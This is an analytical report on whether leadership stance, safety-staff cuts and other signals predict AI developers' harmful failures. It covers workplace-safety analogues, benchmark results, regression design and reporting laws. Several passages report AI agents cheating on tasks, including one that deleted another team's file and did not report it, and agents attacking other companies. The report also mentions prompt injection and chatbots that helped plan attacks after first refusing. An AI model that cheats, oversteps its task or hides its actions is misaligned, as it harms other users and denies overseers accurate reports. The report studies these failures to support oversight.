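A company's leadership affects how it handles recalls. Roddel's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* describes research which found that companies with women on the board recalled the most dangerous products much faster and were less likely to hide minor defects. Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds* covers a study of 2,144 device recalls, in which companies took longer to announce recalls when the chief executive owned more of the stock.

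Suppose two companies each discover ten minor defects in a year. One recalls eight of the affected products and the other recalls three. The more careful company would look nearly three times as dangerous in a count of recalls, even though its products were no worse and its customers were better protected.

Recall counts are also hard to compare between companies with different product ranges. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* found that companies with a wider range of products and a focus on research and development were more likely to have recalls. A company that sells more kinds of device has more opportunities to get one wrong, just as an AI developer with an image generator, a chatbot and a video tool has more ways to fail than one with only a chatbot.

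### Earnings pressure and debt

Companies have less discretion over workplace injuries than over recalls, and researchers have linked injuries to several kinds of financial pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies whose profits just met or beat stock analysts' forecasts, since such companies have often strained to reach the target. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

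*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher at firms that only just met earnings expectations. The higher rates were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and oversight, and with higher output per employee. The link between just meeting expectations and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts. Managers under pressure may neglect safety less when injuries are expensive.

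This finding helps explain injuries more than it helps predict them. The injuries occurred in the same period as the earnings, and outsiders can't tell that a firm has only just met a target until it publishes its results. The measure also can't be calculated for companies without analysts' forecasts, which excludes AI developers that haven't sold shares to the public.

Debt is an earlier predictor of injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Injuries were related to debt in each of the two previous years but not to debt in the same year or later, which makes it less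 likely that the injuries caused the debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw also show how a signal can help predict injuries without causing them. Firms with more cash had lower injury rates, but the relation disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself over time. Some lasting difference between firms, such as better management, may explain the original pattern. An insurer could still use cash to predict which firms are more dangerous. To test whether money itself affects safety, the researchers examined three events that suddenly changed some firms' cash flow, including the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injury rates by about 8 to 12 percent.

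The choice of outcome measure can reverse the result. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. They point out that the study had a small sample, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule an inspector would check. An AI developer could similarly comply with every published standard and still have a high harm rate.

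### Layoffs

The evidence that layoffs cause accidents is weaker than people commonly assume. *Layoffs and the mental health and safety of remaining workers* (Elser, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2019) followed 15,502 workers at 30 US plants of one aluminium manufacturer from 2003 to 2013. Eight of the plants lost at least 20 percent of their hourly workforce in a single quarter. The study compared injuries among the remaining workers in that quarter with injuries a year earlier, then subtracted the change at plants without layoffs.

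Layoffs left recorded injuries about the same or slightly lower, though the researchers had expected a rise. About 3.8 percent of workers had a recorded injury in an average quarter, and layoffs changed this by −0.6 percentage points (margin of error −1.3 to +0.1).

Actual injuries may have followed a different trend from reported ones. Prescriptions for opioid painkillers rose by 1.6 percentage points during the layoffs, and Elser and colleagues suggest that some workers may have hidden injuries to protect their jobs and then sought treatment for the pain. They also mention other possibilities, such as workers filling prescriptions before losing their health insurance. *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* supports the idea of hidden injuries with Austrian data. It found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to be fired later, and that workers reported fewer moderate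 accidents when they thought dismissals were likely.

An older study got the result that Elser and colleagues had expected. ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001) describes psychologists' survey of 237 poultry workers at plants that were reorganising. Those who feared for their jobs paid less attention to safety and had more injuries. Elser and colleagues used company records, so underreporting to employers could explain the difference. Being injured may also have made workers more worried about losing their jobs.

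None of this research closely matches cuts to trust and safety teams. The aluminium company laid off hourly workers, not specifically the people who prevent accidents. Caskey and Ozel's result on discretionary spending is a better comparison because that spending can include training and oversight.

### What carries over to AI developers

The safety-climate studies rely on surveys of employees' views, and nobody has comparable surveys for the main AI developers. Employees see what a manager does when a launch is late, while outsiders mostly hear speeches and read company documents, which can be misleading. *Safewash! Risk attenuation and the (Mis)reporting of corporate safety performance to investors* examined 239 annual reports from Australia's 50 largest listed companies. Firms in hazardous industries published more injury figures than others, but the figures mainly covered frequent, minor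 injuries and left out how severe injuries were.

Leaders also adjust what they say to their audience. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part, and that firms with more analysts had lower injury rates. Managers' statements might therefore predict injuries partly because outside scrutiny affects both. Researchers have also used software to score the values executives express on these calls, and firms with higher corporate culture scores had fewer injuries. This gives some support for using public statements as predictors, but the scores covered broad values such as innovation and integrity, and an executive can value integrity and still oppose content moderation.

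The victims also differ. Safety-climate research mostly concerns accidents that hurt employees or damage their workplace, so employees have strong reasons to notice when managers stop caring about safety. A chatbot's harmful output mostly affects users and other people, such as the women in Grok's pictures. Staff at an AI company could feel safe at work and think highly of management while the company's product harmed strangers. The medical recall studies are closer to the AI case because they concern harm to patients.

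Injury data are also far more complete than AI incident data, which come mainly from news stories. Most of these studies rely on logs that US employers must keep, and the law defines what belongs in them. Even so, Beus and colleagues cite an official audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported.

Withdrawing a model is the nearest AI equivalent of a recall, and is just as ambiguous. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, they confirmed that something had gone wrong but also limited the harm. A count of withdrawals would make these companies look worse than a company that left a faulty feature running.

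Small effects would also be hard to detect. Caskey and Ozel could detect a 12 percent difference because they had tens of thousands of records. If one AI developer had 100 harmful events and another with the same exposure had 112, chance could easily explain the gap, because the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 15 at random. Differences between AI developers may be much larger than 12 percent, since their products and limits vary so much. But if those differences are only as large as the effect of financial pressure on injuries, a comparison of a dozen companies would probably miss them.

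## Testing the relation across AI developers

Seven AI developers have public records detailed enough to compare. The table lists each company's best-known failure of a released product and whether outsiders could have seen either of two signals before the failure became public.

| Developer and failure | Leader publicly opposed moderation | Reported loss or break-up of safety staff | Type of failure |
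|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes, at Twitter | Hateful text, sexualised images |
| Meta: chatbot rules, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Romantic or sensual conversations with children |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | Yes | Flattery |
| Google: Gemini, February 2024 | No | Yes | Historically false images |
| Microsoft: Bing, February 2023 | No | No | Threats and hostility |
| Character.AI: lawsuit, October 2024 | No | No | Alleged emotional and sexual relationships with a minor |
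| Anthropic: none comparable | No | Two public resignations in 2026 | None |

Release speed is missing because nobody has comparable testing times for these companies.

As a warning of any major failure, a leader's opposition to moderation has two hits (xAI and Meta), four misses and no false alarms. Staff losses have four hits and two misses, plus one false alarm if Anthropic's two resignations count as a loss. These results also depend on the definition of a failure. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes attacks on other companies by unreleased AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those attacks counted, every company would have a failure, and neither signal could distinguish between companies.

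The two hits for stance are very weak evidence, because six of the seven companies had a failure. Two companies picked at random would both have had failures 71 percent of the time. The result is slightly more interesting for the kinds of failure that moderation deals with. Three companies (xAI, Meta and Character.AI) had failures involving sexual or hateful material, and two companies picked at random would both be among those three 1 time in 7. That is suggestive at most, and one of the two hits is the case that prompted the hypothesis.

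A bigger problem is that six of the companies are in the table because their products failed, so there was almost no chance of finding false alarms. Suppose ten other developers have had no major failures, and four of them are run by people who have complained about censorship. Adding these ten would change the stance signal's record from two correct warnings out of two to two out of six.

### Giving every model the same test

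A standardised test gives each model the same tasks, so press attention can't affect the score, and exposure is the number of attempts. One such test, part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the tracker as a public record of safety results on December 1, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

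| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's best and worst models are 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the 50.1 points between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Gemini models come from a company with one chief executive and one public position on moderation, so leadership stance, measured once per company, can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between two versions of Opus without a change of leader. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), but not wide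 enough to account for the gap at Google.

This makit hard to say what "Google's rate" is. The harm rate depends on exposure, so a fair figure would be an average weighted by use. If Gemini 3.8 Flash handled 90 percent of Google's agent tasks and Gemini 4 Neon handled the rest, Google's average would be 57 percent, worse than Grok 4.7. With the shares reversed, it would be 13 percent. A researcher would need to know how much people used each model to rank the two companies.

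A stance on moderation should also predict cheating less well than it predicts most other failures. Grok's high cheating rate is better evidence of general haste or of a training method that encourages shortcuts. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, launched the model in September with safety upgrades. Those upgrades may have addressed other risks.

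Models from the same company sometimes behave much more consistently. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4, 12.6 and 14.1 percent of runs, and chance could explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its model, not just on how capable the model is. Developers reuse training methods, so some lasting difference between companies is plausible, but it may be unrelated to what their leaders say in public.

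The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anyone who combines these tests into a single safety score for a company has to weight them, and could choose the weights to suit a conclusion.

Test scores can mislead if developers train for a known test or its questions end up in training data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an evaluator may have a conflict of interest when it sells services to the companies it tests. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public ones itself and keeps the questions private. Keeping questions private probably helps, though not always. In the paper's simulated market of AI developers,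 customers and regulators, switching to private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. These results come from a simulation and still need to be checked against real companies.

### Tests of hateful and other harmful output

The best comparative evidence for the hypothesis comes from a test of how chatbots handle antisemitism and extremism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations that ADL held between August and October 2025. They included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. ADL tried to imitate ordinary users rather than people deliberately attacking the models. Some models readily wrote hateful material, including a YouTube script that blamed "Jewish-controlled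 central banks" for economic collapses.

JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists the scores out of 100:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

The two lowest scores belong to the two companies whose leaders had publicly opposed moderation, and both leaders did so before the test began. There are 15 ways to choose two companies out of six, so if stance had no relation to the scores, these two companies would have a 1 in 15 chance of scoring lowest.

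But Grok shouldn't really count, because its "MechaHitler" posts, a few weeks before ADL started testing, helped suggest the hypothesis. Without Grok, Meta came last of five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 5. Llama is also a model that other companies can download and run, so its score may not describe Meta's own chatbot with all its filters.

The scoring rule also favours the hypothesis. JNS reports that a model earned more for refusing a request and explaining why than for doing what the user asked. That is reasonable for a group that campaigns against antisemitism, but it means the test partly measures how much a chatbot moderates. If a company's leader wants fewer refusals, its model will score lower almost by definition, even if few users are harmed. Much of the variation also has nothing to do with stance. Claude and Gemini are 31 points apart, slightly more than the 28 points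 between Gemini and Grok, though neither Claude nor Gemini comes from a company whose leader is known for attacking moderation.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the hypothesis:

- EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes a preliminary safety index of 17 models from early 2026. Grok 4.20 scored 71, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 66, one point below Google's Gemini 3 Flash.
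- *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 was one of the two weakest of the four models, but the other was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

xAI tends to rank near the bottom, but Google sometimes does too, without the same leadership stance on content moderation. Grok also did badly on both cheating and hateful output, which is what general carelessness would produce. The two tests used different versions of Grok about a year apart, so the comparison is rough.

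Some tests cannot be used to compare companies because every model gets nearly the same result. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four chatbots in a US government test gave information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing. Other tests are too easy, such as SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of 100 blunt requests on topics like self-harm and violence. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* marks it as saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. A comparison of self-harm responses would need harder conversations, such as long ones in which the user's distress becomes clear only gradually.

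ADL later found that every leading chatbot it tested was worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. An English-only test could therefore give a misleading score to a company with many users who write in other languages.

OpenAI's image tests would be a good template for testing sexual output, because they show how much difference the filters make. An outside group could send the same prompts to every developer's image generator, as long as it left out prompts for sexual material involving children.

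The incident databases can also include test results. The OECD's monitor has an entry based on the ADL study, *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), which names Grok although all six models had gaps. Mengesha and colleagues found that three of the 12 self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were reports of safety tests. A researcher comparing incident counts with test scores would need to remove such entries, or the two would agree partly because the incident counts include test results.

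### The nearest published studies

No published study appears to have tested whether leaders' stances on moderation predict AI developers' later harm rates. Allmendinger and colleagues have the most suitable incident data. They identified the companies that provided or deployed each system and sorted the incidents into 24 types of harm, so a researcher could separate hateful output from security faults, for example. But they compared incidents with companies' disclosures and didn't use a company's earlier behaviour to predict its later incidents.

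The closest design is Bonelli's (2026) dataset, *AI Disclosure and Corporate Misconduct Panel (U.S., 2020–2024)*. It follows about 50 to 60 large US companies for five years, giving 250 to 300 yearly records, to study how corporate misconduct relates to how much each company discloses about AI. It also covers executives' power and the oversight they are under. Replacing disclosure with moderation stance and misconduct with harmful output would give something close to the right study. However, all of Bonelli's companies were publicly traded, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in those years, and misconduct by a large company usually doesn't involve a chatbot.

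*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which examines 1,123 incidents, notes a lack of quantitative evidence on whether companies that monitor their own AI systems comply better with the rules. Since this more basic question is unsettled, it would be surprising if someone had already measured the effect of leaders' statements about content moderation.

### Scoring statements without knowing the outcome

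A proper study would first select companies by a rule that ignores their failures. For example, it could include every developer whose chatbot or image generator had at least 10 million monthly users on a fixed date.

For each company, researchers would then collect everything its chief executive said publicly about moderation in a six-month period, including posts, interviews, speeches and testimony. They would use all the statements or a random sample, because searching for memorable quotations would turn up the most extreme ones. An assistant would remove names, dates and products before anyone scored the statements.

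Two or more people would score each statement on a written scale, for instance from −2 for "restrict much more than the law requires" to +2 for "remove only what is illegal". They should score each topic separately. Musk wanted fewer limits on lawful speech and stricter action against spam bots, so averaging the two scores would make him look moderate. They should also score remarks about AI output separately, since an executive may have different views on posts and chatbots.

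Removing names won't always hide who made a statement, because many people would recognise Musk's. The researchers could ask the scorers to guess who made each statement, then repeat the analysis without the statements whose speakers were guessed correctly. People other than the scorers should classify the failures, without knowing which company each one came from.

The researchers should report Cohen's kappa for the scorers. Popchanovska and colleagues compared two sets of labels on 300 items in their study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. For one rare category, both sets applied the label to 15 items, neither applied it to 272, and they disagreed on 13. That is 95.7 percent agreement, which sounds excellent, but two scorers who rarely used the label would agree on 86.6 percent of items by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

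$$\kappa = \frac{0.957 - 0.866}{1 - 0.866} \approx 0.68$$

Kappa for the other categories ranged up to 1. A kappa of 0.68 for moderation stance would be usable but noisy, and such noise usually makes a real relation look weaker than it is.

The study also needs a rule for what counts as one failure, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. It isn't clear whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, or how to count a single fault that affects many people. For a regression, the simplest choice is to count each separate fault once and record the number of people it harmed as a measure of severity.

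### The regression

The standard tool for this kind of data is a count regression, which estimates how the expected number of events depends on other things. Let $\mu_{i,t+1}$ be the expected number of failures at company $i$ in the next period. Then

$$\log \mu_{i,t+1} = \log E_{i,t+1} + \alpha_i + \gamma_{t+1} + \beta S_{i,t} + \delta X_{i,t}$$

The terms are:

- $E$ is exposure. Statisticians call $\log E$ an offset, because its coefficient is fixed at 1. At the same harm rate, a company with twice as much use should have twice as many failures.
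- $\alpha_i$ is the company effect, a separate constant for each company that absorbs whatever doesn't change about it.
- $\gamma$ is the period effect, which absorbs anything that affects every company at once, such as a new law or a burst of media interest in AI.
- $S_{i,t}$ is the signal, measured one period before the failures. This lag keeps a leader's reaction to a scandal from counting as a warning of it.
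- $X$ stands for other facts about the company's products, such as whether they include an image generator or post replies in public.

The result of interest is $\beta$. If $S$ is 1 for companies with the signal and 0 for the rest, companies with the signal have $e^{\beta}$ times the harm rate of the others. For example, a $\beta$ of 0.69 means about double the rate.

Model capability belongs in $X$ too. *HarmProfile*, which collects harmful answers from leading models, found that more capable models fail in more harmful and more varied ways. A developer with the strongest model could therefore look careless for reasons unrelated to its leader.

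The simplest version of this regression assumes that failure counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. But failures tend to cluster, since one bad update can cause several, and the Poisson version then makes results look more certain than they are. A negative binomial version would be safer because it allows extra variance.

Company effects make the role of stance hard to isolate when a leader's view doesn't change. Musk has opposed moderation for as long as xAI has existed, so $\alpha_i$ absorbs his view along with the company's design choices, its finances and everything else that has stayed the same. $\beta$ can be estimated only from companies whose signal changes. Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025 is the clearest change, though he had already defended free expression in 2019.

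The sensible solution is to run the regression both with and without company effects. Leaving them out compares companies with one another, which is enough if the aim is only to forecast, while including them compares each company with its own past, which is closer to showing a cause. In Cohn and Wardlaw's research on workplace safety, cash predicted injuries without company effects but not with them, and the same could easily be true of leadership stance.

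The offset doesn't correct for reporting propensity, so $\beta$ will include any extra press attention that a leader's statements attract. One remedy is to count two kinds of failure, hateful or sexual output and everything else, and let the effect of the signal differ between them:

$$\beta S_{i,t} + \theta\,(S_{i,t} \times C)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for hateful or sexual output and 0 for factual errors and cheating, and the regression also needs a separate term for $C$. Then $e^{\theta}$ is the ratio $D$ from the earlier comparison of content failures with other failures, and $\beta$ includes the effect of attention that affects both kinds equally. A better remedy is to use failures on a standardised test as the outcome, with the number of attempts as exposure, because the test records every failure.

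The regression should also include each company's failure rate or test score from the previous period, because past incidents predicted later ones well at the chemical plants that Bergman and colleagues studied. $\beta$ should then measure only what a leader's statements add to a prediction based on the company's record.

With four signals, three kinds of failure and two possible lags, a researcher can run 24 versions of the test. If none of the signals predicted anything and the 24 results were independent, there would still be about a 71 percent chance of at least one being statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researcher can avoid this problem by registering a plan in advance, which means publishing the list of companies, the scoring scale, the equation and the main outcome before the failures happen, then reporting the result for that outcome whatever it is.

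### How many incidents, and how many companies

Suppose the companies with the signal really do have $R$ times the harm rate of the others, and the two groups have equal exposure. A study has 80 percent power if it would detect that difference 80 percent of the time. At a 5 percent significance level, the number of incidents it should expect in the group without the signal is roughly

$$n = \left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right)\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\ln R}\right)^2$$

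where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The other group should have $R$ times as many.

| True ratio of harm rates | Incidents without the signal | Incidents with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 1,157 | 1,296 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 119 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 9 | 26 |

Detecting a doubled incident rate takes about 74 incidents in total, which seems achievable given the thousands of records in the databases. Detecting a 12 percent difference, the size Caskey and Ozel found for injuries at companies under earnings pressure, takes about 2,450.

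But the formula requires independent incidents, and database records aren't independent. If each fault leads to five records on average, 49 records come from only about ten faults, and a study would need about five times as many records. Sorting by type of harm reduces the numbers further. For sexual images in particular, many records don't name a developer.

The number of companies is a more serious limit, because a leader's stance applies to the whole company, so each company provides only one data point. If one of eight large developers had a leader who opposed moderation, and that company had the highest harm rate, the result would be weak evidence of a relation even with perfect measurements. If stance had no relation to harm, each company would be equally likely to have the highest rate, so the company whose leader opposed moderation would have it 1 time in 8.

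| Companies | Flagged | Result | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | it has the highest harm rate | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| 8 | 2 | they have the two highest rates | 1 in 28 (3.6%) |
| 8 | 2 | both are among the three highest | 3 in 28 (10.7%) |
| 20 | 1 | it has the highest harm rate | 1 in 20 (5%) |

If two flagged companies ranked in the last two places, the result would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, but only just. If one unflagged company had a bad year and ranked between them, the result would no longer be significant. With only one flagged company, a study would need at least 20 developers to reach the 5 percent level, even if that company ranked last.

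Collecting data for longer doesn't solve this. Ten more years of Grok's output would show very precisely how harmful Grok is, but xAI would still be one company. Treating each half-year as a new observation in a regression would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Researchers can avoid this mistake by shuffling the stance labels among whole companies and checking how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one. The probabilities in the table come from this method.

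Adding smaller developers, including those whose models anyone can download, would help more, although their exposure is harder to estimate. Studying companies that change leaders, or whose executives change their minds, would also help more, because a researcher could compare the same company before and after the change.

Staffing and release speed are easier to study than stance because they change more often. Testing time differs even between models from the same company, so a researcher could compare releases instead of companies. Google's results suggest this would be worthwhile. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had a much shorter test period than Gemini 4 Neon, that might help explain the gap between their results, which no fact about Google's leadership can explain. The 20 models in Gray Swan's cheating test would be a reasonable start if their developers published each model's testing time.

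Someone could register a small version of the stance test now by predicting, for example, that xAI and Meta will have the two worst scores among eight named developers on a test of hateful and sexual output in 2027. A random guess would have a 1 in 28 chance of being right. However, anyone who had seen ADL's scores from January 2026 would make nearly the same prediction without knowing what Musk or Zuckerberg thinks about moderation. A harder and more useful test would be to predict the scores of companies that nobody has tested yet, based only on their leaders' statements.

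## How regulators could use the signals

Nobody has properly tested the hypothesis yet, so a regulator who wants to act now has only weak signals. Whether they are good enough depends on how the regulator uses them. If they help the regulator choose which companies to inspect first, a mistake wastes some time on both sides. If they help decide what companies should disclose, a mistake doesn't single anyone out, because a disclosure rule normally applies to every company above a certain size. If the regulator uses them to justify penalties, a mistake punishes a company that did nothing wrong.

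### What a false alarm costs

Suppose 10 of 100 firms will have a serious failure next year. A signal catches 70 percent of those 10 but also flags 20 percent of the other 90.

| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |

Only 7 of the 25 flagged firms fail, or 28 percent. In general, if $b$ is the share of firms that will fail, $h$ the share of those that the signal catches, and $f$ the share of the rest that it flags, then

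$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

This signal could help an inspector choose which firms to visit. Visiting 25 randomly chosen firms would reach 2.5 of the future failures on average, while visiting the 25 flagged firms would reach 7. If an inspection always prevented the failure, visiting a flagged firm would be worthwhile whenever the damage from a failure exceeded about 3.6 times the cost of an inspection. For a randomly chosen firm, the damage would have to exceed 10 times that cost.

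The same signal would be a bad basis for fines, because 18 of the 25 fined firms would not have failed. For a regulator to be 95 percent sure that a flagged firm would fail, the signal could flag only about 0.4 percent of the safe firms instead of 20 percent. Even then, the regulator would be fining firms for failures that hadn't happened yet.

Adding a second signal helps. If it were equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag about 5 of the 7 failing firms and about 4 of the 18 safe ones, so 58 percent of the firms with both flags would fail. But requiring both flags would miss about half of all failures. Real signals overlap, since a company that rushes its releases may also neglect its safety staff, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

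These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI signal. Leading developers are also so few that a regulator could inspect all of them, and a signal would then affect only the order and length of the visits. A signal would save more effort with the thousands of smaller companies that build products on other companies' models, but few of their leaders have said anything publicly about moderation.

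### How bank examiners rate management

Bank supervisors in the US already rate the quality of a bank's management. Under a system called CAMELS, examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. For management, they consider things like how well the board oversees the bank, whether internal controls work, and whether the bank fixed the problems examiners found last time.

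The ratings mostly affect how closely supervisors watch a bank and what it may do. Small banks with good ratings can go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. Poorly rated banks pay more for deposit insurance and may need permission to expand. The ratings are confidential, partly because a published bad score could start a run on the bank.

Bank examiners can read internal records and question staff, so they don't need to guess how a bank is run from its chief executive's speeches. An examiner with similar access to an AI company could check whether the safety team can block a launch, how long testing lasted, and what managers did about warnings. At xAI, an examiner could have seen the ignored warnings in time to act on them.

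Examination doesn't always prevent failure. Supervisors had found weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's governance before it collapsed in March 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. A rating can also go out of date. The safety surveys at chemical plants stopped predicting serious incidents within months, and an AI developer can release several models in that time.

### What AI companies must report

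Existing laws would give an examiner some of this information, but they focus on much larger disasters than most chatbot failures.

| Law | Companies covered | What they must report | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems; makers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | No duty to publish |
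| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the same kind of model | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
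| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Moderation decisions and, for the largest platforms, staffing | Yearly, or twice a year for the largest | Published |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event such as an AI-assisted biological attack. It also covers stolen model weights or a loss of control if someone dies or is injured, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Grok's sexualised images, GPT-4o's flattery and Meta's chatbot rules would almost certainly not have qualified.

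The EU AI Act covers more. Sidhu and colleagues list its categories of serious incident, which include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Grok's images might fit the last category. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident reports go to different authorities, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

Companies have to report less about their safety staff. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework covering their internal governance, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also publish the model's release date, but they do not have to disclose how long they tested it or how many people work on safety.

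The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what safety-climate researchers measure. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code's safety chapter should give the people who manage risk appropriate resources and foster a healthy risk culture, for example by letting employees challenge decisions. The law firm BCLP notes that they must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. However, the code (European Commission, 2025) applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to this information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies should publish summaries when needed to reduce risks. Meta refused to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, about five months before the image scandal, so a signature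 gives little reassurance about a chatbot's everyday output.

The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that requires public staffing figures. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish the number of their content moderators for each official EU language, along with their qualifications. These figures resemble those Australia's regulator obtained from X, but platforms publish them regularly. They cover the people who moderate users' posts, so they would not have shown how small xAI's own safety team was.

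New York may have the easiest way to get such figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement that identifies their main owners and includes anything else the state's new AI office requires. They must renew it every two years and whenever the information materially changes. The office could apparently ask for the size of the safety team, and a large cut to the team would then require a new filing. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the office, can write further rules.

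Employees could be a better source than forms. SB 53 bans retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Directors must receive these reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. The ban on retaliation would do little for someone at X who warned about sexual images, though California's general whistleblower law might help if the images were illegal. New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

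Amendments weakened both laws. A California Legislature analysis lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made confidential any assessments of models used only inside a company. After New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act, the governor reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 signed a final version close to the California law.

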